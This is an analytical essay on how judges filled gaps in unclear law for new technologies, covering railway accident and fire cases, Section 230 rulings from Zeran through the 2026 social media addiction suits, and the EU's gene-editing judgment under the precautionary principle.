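Nicholas Farwell drove engines between Boston and Worcester for two dollars a day, more than he had earned as a machinist. On 30 October 1837 his train ran off the rails at a switch and a wheel crushed his right hand. For the purposes of the ruling, the company accepted that a switchman named Whitcomb had carelessly left the switch in the wrong position. An employer ordinarily had to pay strangers for harm its workers did on the job, but in *Nicholas Farwell vs. The Boston and Worcester Rail Road Corporation*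 (1842), Chief Justice Lemuel Shaw of Massachusetts held that a worker injured by a fellow worker had no such claim.

Shaw reasoned that people who take a dangerous job accept its ordinary risks, including careless colleagues, and that their wages already allow for this. He also thought that barring workers from claiming against their employer for a colleague's carelessness would make work safer, because it would give them more reason to watch one another, report careless colleagues and leave if the employer did nothing. Farwell's lawyers objected that this makes no sense for men who work far apart. Shaw replied that courts could not draw a workable line between departments, since two men at different fires in one smithy may work independently while men hundreds of feet apart on a ropewalk work together. His examples show why a line would be awkward to draw, but they do not show how a driver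 on a moving engine could have supervised a switchman.

Under the three-part test set out earlier, a default decided this case. Shaw called the claim one "of new impression" in Massachusetts, and the authorities he cited against it came from England and South Carolina, so they did not bind him. He relied openly on policy, and a different policy would have sent the claim to a jury. But the policy he gave was safety, and his reasoning was not specific to railways. He suggested that if one company had owned the track and another the trains, the driver might have been able to sue the track's owner. The ruling saved the railway money just as a subsidy would, but the opinion contains no evidence that Shaw intended one. His decision in *Commonwealth v. Hunt* also complicates the subsidy claim. *As Best to Subserve Their Own Interests* discusses the puzzle that he appeared to expand workers' rights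 to act collectively within weeks of deciding Farwell's case.

In July 1854 a New York Central engine, badly managed or in bad condition, set fire to the company's woodshed in Syracuse. Heat and sparks spread the fire to several houses, including one 130 feet away that belonged to Ryan, who had no contract with the railway. His house burned down. In *Ryan v. New York Central R.R. Co* (1866), New York's highest court held that Ryan could not recover his loss from the company, even though it treated the company as negligent.

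Judge Hunt accepted that a railway must pay for a house set on fire directly by sparks from its engine. He imagined the fire passing from A's house to B's and so on to Z's, and thought nobody would seriously say that all the owners could recover. He therefore limited liability to the first building, reasoning that any further spread depends on the wind, the heat and the neighbouring materials, which the company does not control. But he admitted that fires often spread in this way, which makes it hard to call the result unexpected.

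Hunt's policy reasons explain the line better. He argued that prudence could not prevent every fire in a city and no private fortune could pay for a large one, so unlimited liability would mean "the destruction of all civilized society". Householders could insure their own homes but not their neighbours'. He added that nobody seemed to have sued the Harpers, wealthy publishers whose workman had thrown a lighted match into a vat of camphene and started a fire that destroyed much other property.

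This case also meets the test. Hunt conceded that he could not reconcile some of the older authorities with his view, so precedent did not dictate the result. With negligence assumed, a different leaning would have compensated Ryan. The rule protected a householder whose lamp overturned as much as a railway, so the leaning was not exactly in favour of new technology. Hunt argued that some losses are too large to put on one defendant. A developer could make the same argument after an AI catastrophe, and if a court accepted it, victims of the greatest harms would have the least protection.

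New York soon narrowed Ryan's rule, though it did not abandon it. In *Webb v. Rome, Watertown & Ogdensburgh Railroad* (1872), a fire had spread through dry grass and rubbish beside the track to a neighbour's woodland. Railway employees testified that the engine had the best known devices for containing sparks, but the New York Court of Appeals still left negligence to the jury and held the company liable. It remarked that it was "not a novel proposition" that someone who carelessly lets a fire spread to adjoining land must pay. In *Hoffman v. King* (1899), the court explained that the company's neglect in letting the rubbish pile up was as bad as throwing the burning coal onto the neighbour's land.

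The strongest words in favour of industry came in *Losee v. Buchanan* (1873), a New York case about a paper mill whose boiler exploded and landed on Harvey Losee's neighbouring property. The first trial judge held the mill's owners liable regardless of the care they had taken, but a higher court ordered a second trial at which Losee had to prove negligence. The state's highest court upheld that requirement and rejected *Rylands*. "We must have factories, machinery, dams, canals and railroads," Judge Earl wrote. In his view, neighbours are compensated for accidental damage by sharing in the general good and by having the right to run the same machines on their own land.

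Losee did better than this passage suggests. *The Floodgates of Strict Liability* (Shugerman, 2000) describes the explosion as involving no negligence by the owner, but the judgment records that the jury found the paper company negligent. Only Buchanan and Bullard, two of the men who managed it, escaped liability. It is also doubtful that Earl had a gap to fill, because he could cite many American decisions that required proof of carelessness when a mill dam burst or a fire escaped. The main New York case on the other side made a canal company pay for damage from rocks that its blasting had thrown against a house, and Earl distinguished it because the blasting was a direct act. If these analogies settled the question, the sentence about factories did not affect the outcome, and neither did the imaginary judge's paragraph on the promise of floating homes.

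Pennsylvania offers better evidence of a pro-innovation default. Shugerman recounts that its supreme court approved *Rylands* in 1878 and 1880, in a dispute involving a coal company. On a further appeal in the same dispute in 1886, the court rejected the rule, partly because strict liability would threaten the coal industry, "a great public interest". Because the court decided both ways on the same facts, it was not following a settled rule.

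American courts' resistance to *Rylands* did not last long. In 1889 a dam owned by a club of rich businessmen burst above Johnstown, Pennsylvania, and killed some 2,000 people. New York, New Jersey and Pennsylvania had all rejected *Rylands*, and all three reversed their position in the 1890s. By Shugerman's count, fifteen states and the District of Columbia had accepted the English strict liability rule by the early 1910s, nine more states leaned towards it, five wavered and only three consistently rejected it. The count is based on approving citations, so it is better evidence of what judges endorsed than of how often strict liability made industrial firms pay.

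### Engine sparks and Acts of Parliament

English judges asked whether Parliament had authorised the use of locomotives. In *Vaughan v Taff Vale Railway* (1860), sparks from a locomotive burned a landowner's wood beside the line, although the company had taken every practicable precaution. The Court of Exchequer held the company liable. The Exchequer Chamber reversed that decision, reasoning that Parliament had permitted the company to run locomotives and that this permission covered any damage that care could not prevent.

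In *Jones v Festiniog Railway* (1868), sparks from an engine burned a haystack in north Wales, and again the company had taken reasonable care. But its Act, passed in 1832 when the promoters planned to use horses, gave it no express power to run steam engines. The company therefore had to pay under the rule Blackburn had laid down in *Rylands* two years earlier.

In *Vaughan*, the judges had to supply a default because the Act that authorised locomotives did not say who should pay for unavoidable fires. They treated permission to run the engine as a defence to the claim for compensation. This resembles deference to a regulator, except that the judges deferred to Parliament. *Jones* did not require a default, because a precedent already covered dangerous things kept on land. Neither decision depended on a judge's opinion of what railways did for the economy. Still, companies commonly had statutory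 power to use steam, so *Vaughan* protected much of the industry.

Baron Bramwell, who had sided with the landowner in the lower court, explained two years later why victims should not be left to bear such losses. In *Bamford v Turnley* (1862), a case about a neighbour's brick-burning, he argued that a railway benefits the public only if its gains exceed the losses it causes, in which case those who gain can afford to compensate those who lose. Earl's theory that the general good repays the neighbour assumes that gains and losses are spread over roughly the same people. It works poorly when one person loses a house and gains only slightly cheaper paper.

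### What the ordinary cases show

A few famous judgments cannot show what courts generally did, so for a 1981 article the tort scholar Gary Schwartz read every tort opinion that the supreme courts of New Hampshire and California issued in the nineteenth century. California had almost none before 1860, so in 1989 he added every such opinion from South Carolina, Maryland and Delaware between 1800 and 1860. *The Torts History Scholarship of Gary Schwartz* (Rabin, 2002) describes his method.

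In these five states, Schwartz found neither the strict early law nor the lenient later law that Horwitz describes. He argued that the early cases Horwitz relied on did not establish strict liability. Once railways arrived, the courts demanded considerable care from them, seldom accepted cost as a justification for running a risk, and hesitated to dismiss a claim because the victim had also been careless. They sometimes held carriers to a standard between negligence and strict liability. Peter Karsten, also cited in H2O's casebook notes, likewise denied that nineteenth-century claimants faced new obstacles.

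Schwartz made exceptions for injuries caused by government and for injuries at work. An injured employee faced the fellow-servant rule from *Farwell*, the argument that he had accepted the known dangers of the job, and the rule that any carelessness of his own defeated his claim. The workplace exception covers a great many injuries. According to figures Gifford takes from the historian John Fabian Witt, 314 of every 100,000 railway workers died on the job in 1890. In Pennsylvania's anthracite mines in the 1850s and 1860s, about 6% of the workforce died every year.

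Schwartz and Horwitz also relied on different states. Schwartz left out New York, Massachusetts and Pennsylvania, apparently because he thought earlier historians had relied on them too much, and the American judgments most helpful to Horwitz come from those states. Schwartz's study therefore cannot show that their courts did not favour industry, but it is good evidence that they were not representative of the whole country. Rabin accepts most of Schwartz's reading but doubts that the fault principle was as strong as Schwartz believed, because courts often held that a defendant owed the victim only a limited duty of care, or none. A careless defendant who owes no duty is not liable, so a court can apply a demanding negligence standard where it finds a duty and still leave many victims without a claim. Wahl, in *Twice-Told Tales*, separates the question whether American law changed from the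 question whether redistribution explains the change. Schwartz's evidence is stronger on the second question, and by 1989 he preferred to avoid "sweeping statements" on the first.

### Whether the machines changed the law

Gifford thinks Horwitz was right that the law moved from strict liability to negligence between about 1820 and 1870, but wrong about why. He argues that technology caused the change. Earlier accidents had involved human and animal power, and locomotives did far worse damage. By the 1890s American railway accidents were killing about 6,000 people and injuring 40,000 a year. Victims were also better placed to sue. Large companies had money to pay damages, lawyers began to work for a share of the award, and from 1848 the states gradually abolished the rule that had barred injured people from testifying in their own cases.

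Gifford argues that four things determine which liability rule a society adopts for a new machine: how often it injures people, how badly, how hard it is to prove a claim, and how useful people think the machine is. For railways, judges weighed the rising total cost of injuries against the benefits and chose negligence. Where injured workers later found it too hard to prove their claims, legislatures moved to compensation without fault.

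The account has a good explanation for why the older law is hard to describe. Before 1840 hardly anyone sued over an accident, and lawyers argued about which form of action to use rather than whether the defendant had been at fault. Courts therefore had few chances to apply the strict rule that Horwitz and Gifford both see in that period.

This explanation is less convincing as a rival to the subsidy thesis. Judges who limit liability because they value a technology are applying a pro-innovation default, whether or not they want to favour the rich. The technology cannot have determined the choice either, because Prussia ran the same kind of locomotives under strict liability from 1838. The timing is also a problem. Farwell lost in 1842. *Brown v Kendall*, the leading Massachusetts decision requiring proof of fault, came in 1850 and concerned a man who hit a bystander with a stick while separating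 two fighting dogs. Kenneth Abraham and G. Edward White, whom Gifford discusses, place the great rise in injury claims ten or twenty years after railways had become a dominant form of transport. Judges could have feared such a rise before it came, but they do not mention one in their opinions in these early cases.

### How the gap closed

Legislatures dealt with fires earliest. In 1840 Massachusetts made railways liable for fires from their engines, without proof of carelessness, and gave them a legal interest in the buildings along the line so that they could insure those buildings. This avoided the difficulty of insuring other people's houses that Hunt later raised in New York. Shaw himself applied the statute in 1847 to a house that had caught fire from a neighbouring building, and made the railway pay. English landowners had to wait for the Railway Fires Act 1905, which covered only farmland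 and crops, up to £100.

Workers waited longer for legal protection. In 1887 Massachusetts made employers liable for the negligence of anyone in charge of a railway signal, switch, engine or train, which covered the kind of accident Farwell had. In 1893 Congress required automatic couplers and better brakes on interstate trains. Under the same law, a worker hurt on a train that broke these rules was not treated as having accepted the risk. A federal act of 1908 abolished the fellow-servant rule for railway workers, although they still had to prove negligence.

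Between 1911 and 1921, forty-three states adopted workers' compensation. Injured workers no longer had to prove that their employer was at fault, and employers lost their old defences. In return, workers gave up the right to a jury and any payment for pain and suffering, and received only part of their lost wages. Gifford cites an estimate that legal and insurance costs had consumed 40 to 60% of what employers paid out before the change. Afterwards, lawyers took at most 5% of what workers received.

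| Ruling | Did a default decide it? | What changed the rule | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Farwell* (1842) | Yes, on grounds of safety | Massachusetts employers' liability law (1887), then workers' compensation (1911) | 45, then 69 |
| *Vaughan* (1860) | Yes, by deferring to Parliament | Railway Fires Act (1905), for farmland and crops | 45 |
| *Ryan* (1866) | Yes, from fear of ruinous liability | The same court, for fires that reach adjoining land (1872) | 6 |
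| *Jones* (1868) | No, a precedent covered it | Not needed, as the victim won | None |
| *Losee* (1873) | Doubtful | New York accepted *Rylands* (1890s) | About 20 |

New York's judges corrected their own rulings on damaged property within a generation, but injured workers had to rely on legislatures. Employers' interests help to explain why reform took longer for workers. While the fellow-servant rule held, companies had little reason to want a statute. By 1900 some legislatures and courts had begun to abolish the rule, and Gifford reports that large employers feared juries would soon make them pay full damages. Fixed, limited compensation then suited them better than the common law. Their total costs still rose because many more workers claimed, but they no longer risked an enormous verdict in a single case.

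New York's legislature passed a compulsory workers' compensation scheme in 1910, but the state's highest court struck it down in *Ives v South Buffalo Railway* (1911), holding that the constitution did not allow the state to make an employer pay without fault. The ruling prevented legislators from changing a fault rule that judges had made in the previous century. Voters amended the state constitution in 1913, and a new compensation law took effect in 1914.

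## Judges and the early internet: a statute read broadly

Nineteenth-century judges made most of the law on railway accidents themselves. American judges had to do the same for the first online services for about five years, until Congress passed a statute on the subject in 1996. They then read the statute so broadly that companies hosting other people's words escaped most injury claims for more than two decades.

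### A newspaper, a bookshop or a telephone line

In the early 1990s, subscribers to services such as CompuServe and Prodigy posted messages on electronic bulletin boards. Some messages were defamatory, meaning false and damaging to someone's reputation, and the author was often anonymous, so victims sued the service. Defamation law had rules for three older businesses that a service might resemble. A newspaper is liable for a defamatory statement it prints, much as if it had written it. A bookseller or library, which lawyers call a distributor, is liable only if it knew or had reason to know of the statement. A telephone company is almost never liable for what callers say.

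In *Cubby v CompuServe* (1991), a federal court in New York treated an online service like a bookshop. CompuServe had hired an outside firm to run a journalism forum, which carried a newsletter that allegedly defamed a rival. Judge Leisure called the service "an electronic, for-profit library" with no more control over the newsletter than a newsstand would have, and ruled for CompuServe. *The CompuServe Case* (1992), published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, welcomed the decision as a possible model for other courts. It added in passing that the reasoning did not fit Prodigy, another online service.

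Prodigy sold itself as a family service and compared itself with a newspaper. It had content guidelines, software that screened messages for offensive language, and "board leaders" who could delete what users wrote. In October 1994 an anonymous user accused a securities firm, Stratton Oakmont, of criminal fraud, and the firm sued. Computer underground Digest's *Volume 7, Issue 44* (1995) reprinted the judgment of 24 May 1995, in which Justice Stuart Ain held that Prodigy was a publisher. Ain agreed with *Cubby* that the law should generally treat bulletin boards like bookshops, but thought Prodigy had accepted greater liability by choosing to edit. He was not persuaded by Prodigy's objection that nobody could read 60,000 messages a day. He also dismissed the fear that services would now stop moderating, because he expected customers who wanted a family service to pay enough to cover the extra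 risk. Even so, under the two rulings a service that deleted some bad messages faced greater liability than one that deleted none.

A few years later, a New York appeals court compared Prodigy to a telephone company, though another New York court had earlier compared it to a newspaper. In an opinion available on FindLaw, the appeals court applied a telephone company precedent that predated personal computers and found that Prodigy had played no part in spreading some offensive emails and posts.

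### What Congress left open

Congress openly set out to overturn Ain's ruling, according to the Digital Media Law Project's *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (2007). The House passed a first version of the new rule in August 1995, before Prodigy and Stratton Oakmont settled that October. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act became law in February 1996. It forbids courts to treat an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. It also preempts, or displaces, inconsistent state law.

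Congress responded in under nine months. Elhauge's theory predicts a quick response when a court rules against a side with good access to legislators. But the wider bill was already pending, as Ain noted, so his ruling was not the only reason Congress acted so quickly.

The new section plainly protected a service in Prodigy's position. It did not mention distributors, so it left open whether a service was liable, as a bookseller would be, for leaving up an unlawful message after being told about it.

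### Zeran's telephone

On 25 April 1995, six days after the Oklahoma City bombing, someone posted an advertisement on an America Online (AOL) bulletin board for T-shirts with jokes about the attack. It told buyers to ring "Ken" and gave the phone number of Kenneth Zeran, a Seattle man who ran his business from home and could not easily change his number. Further advertisements followed, and by 30 April he was receiving an abusive call about every two minutes. He rang AOL repeatedly. Its staff promised to remove the first post and close the account, but refused to publish a retraction. Zeran sued AOL for removing the messages too slowly, refusing the retraction and failing to screen out later posts. He did not sue the author, whose identity remained unknown.

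Zeran argued that AOL was like a bookseller who had been warned about a book. In his view, Congress had protected services only from being treated as publishers, so they could still be liable as distributors once they had notice. A federal appeals court unanimously rejected this argument in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), in an opinion by Chief Judge Wilkinson. It was the first federal appeals ruling on the section, according to *Court finds America Online protected from suit over content* (1997), a report from the press freedom group RCFP.

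Wilkinson's first reason was the meaning of "publisher" in defamation law, where everyone who takes part in spreading a statement publishes it, including booksellers. He concluded that distributors are a type of publisher whose liability depends on knowledge, so the ban on treating AOL as a publisher also bars treating it as a distributor.

Most of his argument was about consequences. Every complaint would force a service to investigate, judge whether the message was defamatory, and decide immediately whether to keep it. Because the service could be liable for leaving a message up but not for taking it down, it would delete whatever people complained about, true or false. It would also stop looking for bad messages, since finding them would increase its knowledge and therefore its liability. And anyone who disliked a post could threaten the service with a lawsuit just by complaining. The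 worry about true statements was realistic. Stratton Oakmont's president was convicted of securities fraud a few years after the firm sued Prodigy, and a firm like that has every reason to complain about true posts.

Zeran also relied on the canon of interpretation that judges should preserve common law rules unless Congress speaks directly to the question. Wilkinson replied that Congress had spoken directly to it by using the word "publisher".

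### Plain reading or default

Wilkinson presented immunity as the plain meaning of the section, which is a reasonable reading of the language. But *Cubby* and *Stratton Oakmont* had both used "publisher" for newspapers, as distinct from distributors. Congress was responding to *Stratton Oakmont*, and a legislator who had just read Ain's judgment in that case could easily have had the narrower meaning in mind. *Zeran v. AOL: Why the Fourth Circuit is Wrong* (Journal of Internet Law, 1998) criticized the ruling within months, and Justice Clarence Thomas raised similar doubts in 2020. Because "publisher" had two established legal meanings, the first condition for a default, that ordinary sources did not settle the question, seems to hold.

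The second condition holds, with a qualification. The court relied on the general needs of online speech and business, but it found them in the statute, where Congress had declared a policy of keeping the online market "unfettered by Federal or State regulation". Judge Earl's sentence about factories and railways in *Losee* had no such backing. Wilkinson applied Congress's stated preference to a question Congress had not addressed. He wrote that "we will not assume that Congress intended to leave liability upon notice intact". He could as easily have declined to assume that Congress meant to abolish that liability, and the canon supported doing so.

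A judge whose default was to put preventing serious harm first would have let the claim continue, although Zeran would still have had to prove that AOL acted too slowly, and the parties disagreed about when it removed the first post. *Zeran* is therefore better described as a pro-innovation default with legislative support than as a plain reading of the statute.

The ruling was especially valuable to the industry because AOL won on the pleadings, before either side had to produce evidence.

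### The argument for leaving it to Congress

The Supreme Court had protected a new technology in a different way in *Sony v Universal* (1984). Film studios sued Sony because buyers of its Betamax video recorders were copying films from television. The Copyright Act did not say whether the maker of a copying machine is liable for what its customers copy. The court held by five votes to four that Sony was not liable, because the recorder was capable of substantial lawful uses. It borrowed this test from patent law, an example of analogical extension. Justice John Paul Stevens reasoned that Congress is better able than judges to balance the interests that a new technology affects, and that it is not a court's job to apply laws that have not yet been written.

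Like any dismissal, this left the claimants to bear the loss. But the case was unusually well suited to waiting. The studios were rich and organised and could take their complaint to Congress, so a mistake would have been easy to correct. They had also failed to prove that home recording harmed them, and little needed correcting in the end because home video soon became one of their main sources of income.

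Zeran had already been harmed and had no industry supporting him. People injured by anonymous posts are the scattered group that Crootof and Ard describe, each with little reason to lobby. Congress overturned the ruling against Prodigy in less than nine months, but it has since made only one substantial cut to the protection, a 2018 exception for sex trafficking.

### Did the law make Silicon Valley?

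Chander (2014), in *How Law Made Silicon Valley*, argues that American judges and legislators deliberately did for internet firms what Horwitz thinks nineteenth-century judges did for industry. He gives the example of a venture capital firm in about 2005 considering a start-up that has millions of users but is losing money and needs more. If courts could hold the start-up responsible for everything its users share, the investment might disappear in damages and legal fees. He argues that reforms to copyright and tort law in the 1990s, together with weak privacy rules, got American start-ups through the stage at which most fail, while European and Asian law held their rivals back.

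Chander has better evidence of intent than Horwitz had, because Congress stated its aim in the statute. He also acknowledges that other people bore the burdens of the resulting innovation, and discloses that Google funded some of the research.

It is harder to show that the policy produced the success. Other scholars point to nearby universities, venture capital and Californian law. Courts in California do not enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor, so knowledge spreads between firms. Stone (2021) reviews these explanations in *The Legal and Institutional Foundations of Silicon Valley's Technological Innovation*. Chander replies that they explain why California did better than the rest of the United States, but not why the United States did better than other countries. That is a fair reply, but American firms also had a huge home market with one main language and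 far more venture capital. Broad immunity is evidently not necessary for large internet companies, since China produced Tencent and Alibaba under rules that make platforms police their users, although its government also kept out many American competitors. Immunity may still have helped the American companies, and Chander accepts that the effects of a law depend on the society around it.

Direct evidence on investment is thin. Chander relies mainly on cases and examples, such as Google and Yahoo placing their search servers outside Japan because they feared its copyright law. A 2011 paper by the economist Josh Lerner found that venture capital investment in cloud computing rose in the United States relative to Europe after a 2008 American ruling allowed a cable company to offer remote video recording. This suggests that investors respond to judgments, but the ruling concerned copyright, so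 the finding does not show how immunity from defamation or injury claims affected investment.

### Europe's condition

Europe adopted roughly the rule Zeran had asked for. Under the E-Commerce Directive of 2000, a company that stores users' content is not liable for illegal material it doesn't know about, provided it acts quickly once it finds out. Member states may not require such companies to monitor everything they store. The European Union kept these rules when it replaced that part of the directive with the Digital Services Act in 2022.

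Europe's experience is one test of Wilkinson's prediction that liability on notice would create "an impossible burden". American copyright law is another. Since 1998 it has protected hosts only if they remove infringing material when the owner complains. YouTube grew under that rule, so the burden was bearable, at least for firms that could pay staff to handle complaints. Wilkinson's other prediction, that services would delete lawful material to be safe, is more plausible, since a host still risks more by keeping a post than by deleting it.

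The comparison also weakens part of Chander's thesis. European hosts did not face strict liability for users' posts, and in his introduction he blames copyright and privacy law for holding back European start-ups. If he is right about that, *Zeran* explains less of the gap between America and Europe than its admirers suppose.

The EU's highest court went the other way in *Google Spain* (2014). Mario Costeja González objected that a search for his name led to newspaper notices from 1998 about an auction of his property to pay social security debts. The applicable 1995 directive placed duties on whoever "controls" the processing of personal data, but did not mention search engines. The court's own Advocate General, who gives independent advice before judgment, had concluded that Google was not generally a controller of the data on other people's pages. The judges disagreed. They read "controller"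 broadly to protect individuals fully, and held that Google must sometimes remove a link from the results for a person's name, even if the page itself is lawful.

The American and European judges each had to apply an old legal word to a new kind of service, and both relied on the purpose of their legislation. Wilkinson thought that purpose favoured the service, while the European judges thought it favoured the person complaining. Google put up a removal form within weeks of the European ruling and continued to operate in Europe.

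### How the protection narrowed

By December 2017, every federal appeals court that had considered the rule in *Zeran* had applied it, according to Law Journal Newsletters' *Zeran v. AOL and Its Inconsistent Legacy* (2017). Courts made narrow exceptions. In 2008, one refused to protect a flat-sharing site from claims over discriminatory questions the site had written itself. The bigger change came when victims' lawyers stopped suing over what users had posted and began suing over how the service worked.

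In 2017 three young men died in Wisconsin when their car left the road at about 113 miles an hour. One of them had opened Snapchat, which had a filter that showed the user's speed on a photo. Their parents claimed that many users believed the app rewarded speeds above 100 miles an hour, and that its maker, Snap, knew this. In *Lemmon v Snap* (2021), the federal appeals court for the western states let the claim proceed. The parents were suing Snap as the maker of a dangerous product, and their case did not depend on anything another user had posted.

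*Anderson v TikTok* (2024) went further, because the claim involved another user's content. Nylah Anderson, aged ten, died after copying a "blackout challenge" video that TikTok's algorithm had recommended to her. Weeks before the ruling, the Supreme Court had described a platform's selection of posts as the platform's own expression. The appeals court in Philadelphia therefore concluded that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech, which Section 230 did not protect because it covers only information that others provide. One judge would also have allowed claims that TikTok kept hosting such videos although it knew of the danger, which is close to Zeran's argument.

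These rulings put claims outside *Zeran*'s scope without overruling it, by classifying the conduct as design or as the company's own speech. Online services had also changed. AOL's bulletin board displayed messages, whereas TikTok chooses a sequence of videos for each user.

### The trials and settlements of 2026

Thousands of young people, school districts and states have sued social media companies, alleging that they designed their services to be addictive. Courts have grouped more than 3,000 cases in California's state courts and a similar number in one federal proceeding, and are trying a few as test cases. *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (Bansal, 2026) reports that the first test trial was held in Los Angeles in February 2026. The jury ordered Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and Google, which owns YouTube, to pay $6 million to a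 20-year-old woman. According to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*, Meta argued that Section 230 barred the claim because she was addicted to other people's content, not to the platforms. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict, and both companies have appealed.

Companies then lost the procedural advantage that AOL had enjoyed. On 10 August 2026, the western appeals court held in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), in an opinion by Judge Nguyen, that Section 230 is a defence to liability and not an immunity from being sued. A company that fails to get a case dismissed under Section 230 must therefore usually go through a trial before it can appeal that decision. Stanciuc (2026), in *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*, notes that the ruling let about 2,400 suits proceed without deciding whether the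 section covers a platform's design.

Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, objects that hosts of every size now face longer and more expensive suits. Masnick and Beadon, in *Section 230*, a collection of posts on the blog Techdirt, argue that early dismissal was the section's main benefit. They have a point, since a small forum may be unable to afford a case it would win. But early dismissal also kept internal documents out of court. Sarah Gardner, a longtime critic of Snap quoted by Bansal, thinks the company settled a case in November to keep such documents from the public.

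Eight days after the ruling, four states took Meta to trial, seeking what Stanciuc puts at $1.4 trillion. On 26 August Meta settled with most states.

| 2026 | Parties | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| February | A young woman against Meta and Google | $6 million verdict, under appeal |
| July | Second Los Angeles test case | TikTok, YouTube and Snap settled; claimant dropped the case against Meta |
| August | New Mexico against Meta | Court ordered Meta to pay for a $567 million fund |
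| 26 August | 47 states, Washington DC and three territories against Meta | Settlement of up to $17.1 billion |
| August | Texas against Meta | Settlement of more than $1 billion |
| September | Alabama against TikTok | Settlement of at least $100 million |
| By 2 November | Two teenagers against Meta, TikTok, YouTube and Snap | Confidential settlements |

JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) gives the breakdown of Meta's settlements with the states. Settlements do not create precedent, so judge-made law cannot develop through them, and much of the law remains unresolved. Bansal quotes Gregory Dickinson, the defender of case-by-case legal development, who thinks the companies have decent arguments on causation because it is hard to show that one feature harmed one person. He suggests they are settling even cases they might win because they fear juries.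 MediaPost's *Meta To SCOTUS* (2026) reports that Meta has asked the Supreme Court to review a Nevada ruling that let similar claims proceed. In 2023 the Court avoided deciding how far Section 230 extends.

The broad reading lasted about 23 years, from *Zeran* in November 1997 to *Lemmon* in May 2021, and almost five more passed before a jury awarded damages for addictive design. Appeals judges and claimants' lawyers did the most to narrow it. State governments also mattered, because they could afford a long trial against Meta, while Zeran could never have afforded one against AOL.

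The Meta settlement now functions partly like a statute. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) describes how Meta, without admitting wrongdoing, agreed to limits on teenagers' night-time and daily use, age checks and an independent auditor. About $12 billion of the settlement is guaranteed, and most of the rest depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap being bound by equivalent limits, through settlements, legislation or verified voluntary compliance. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight more states brought similar claims against OpenAI in October, although courts have yet to settle whether Section 230 covers what a chatbot writes. Meta's auditor will report to a committee of state attorneys general, but the states apparently have to keep the reports confidential, so parents will probably be unable to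 check whether the new limits work.

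## Reading an unclear law in favour of caution

In *Zeran*, Chief Judge Wilkinson faced a word with two legal meanings and chose the one that protected online services. A judge who worries about what a new technology might do can use the same freedom to restrain it. The usual justification is the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against possible serious harm without waiting for proof that it will happen.

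The precautionary principle has a weak form and a strong one. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Few people object to this weak form, which rules out one excuse for delay but does not oblige anyone to act. The best-known strong form is the 1998 Wingspread Statement, in which a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners held that whoever proposes a risky activity should bear the burden of proof. On this view, a firm that cannot show its product is safe may not go ahead. The EU treaties base environmental policy on the precautionary principle without defining it. In *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002), a case about antibiotics in animal feed, an EU court allowed regulators to act while the science was uncertain, but not on a purely hypothetical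 risk.

Precaution favours victims, as strict liability does, but it acts before harm occurs. The mill owners in *Rylands* were free to build their reservoir and had to pay only because the water flooded Fletcher's mine. A precautionary rule would have stopped them filling it until someone had examined the old shafts. Unlike strict liability, precaution does not need an injured claimant or a defendant who can pay. However, someone has to judge the danger in advance, and may block a reservoir that would never have leaked.

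### An exemption for old techniques

Plant breeders have long treated seeds with radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations, then kept the few useful plants. Newer tools such as CRISPR let them cut a gene at a chosen place. Both methods are forms of mutagenesis, which changes an organism's genes without having to add any from another species.

A 2001 EU directive requires firms to obtain an authorisation, based on a risk assessment, before releasing a genetically modified organism (GMO). The directive exempted mutagenesis and did not distinguish existing methods from later ones. The French farmers' union Confédération paysanne and eight other groups asked the French government to revoke the national version of the exemption and ban herbicide-tolerant rape varieties bred by mutagenesis. *Judgment of the Court*, from the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court,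 records that the government refused and the groups sued. A French court then asked the Court of Justice what the exemption covered.

Advocate General Michal Bobek thought the exemption covered mutagenesis in principle, according to Agence Europe's *Organisms obtained by mutagenesis are not, in principle, governed by GMO regulation*. *Is the recent ruling by the CJEU indicative of an irrational fear* reports that he believed lawmakers had meant to exempt every form of mutagenesis, no matter when breeders developed it, because the directive was about plants with foreign genes.

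In July 2018 the judges took a different view. They first held that organisms produced by mutagenesis are GMOs. As Kamann and Cook (2018) explain in *Judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union*, the judges then limited the exemption to techniques that breeders have conventionally used in a number of applications and that have a long safety record. This wording comes from the directive's preamble. Finally, they allowed member states to regulate even the exempt techniques.

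Agence Europe's *ECJ says EU rules apply to new GMOs* reports two reasons for the narrow reading. Editing a plant's own genes can have the same effects as inserting foreign ones, and the new methods produce new varieties far faster and in far greater numbers. The judges concluded that exempting the edited plants would defeat the directive's protective aim and go against the precautionary principle.

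By this report's test, this looks like a precautionary default, because the exemption itself did not settle the question, the court relied on a general reason, and Bobek's reading would have exempted the new crops. But as in *Zeran*, the general reason had legislative support. Precaution is part of the EU treaties and the directive, and the preamble's words about a safety record supported the judges' reading more directly than anything Wilkinson could cite on distributors in *Zeran*.

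Critics object that the judges exempted the less predictable method, since radiation scatters mutations across the whole genome, whereas an edit usually makes a few at chosen places. That is a reasonable point about any single plant, but the judges were more concerned with what breeders could do in a short time, and the safety record of the old methods is little evidence about that.

The judgment still allowed gene-edited crops, but it required their developers to go through the GMO procedure, which can take years and cost millions of euros. Breeding companies later told their trade association, Euroseeds, that they had cut back or dropped gene-editing projects, although they had an interest in saying so. Officials also had trouble enforcing the ruling, because a laboratory often cannot tell a small edit from a natural mutation. In 2023 the court eased the position of some breeders by holding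 that a long-used method of random mutagenesis does not in principle lose its exemption merely because breeders apply it to cells in a dish rather than to whole plants.

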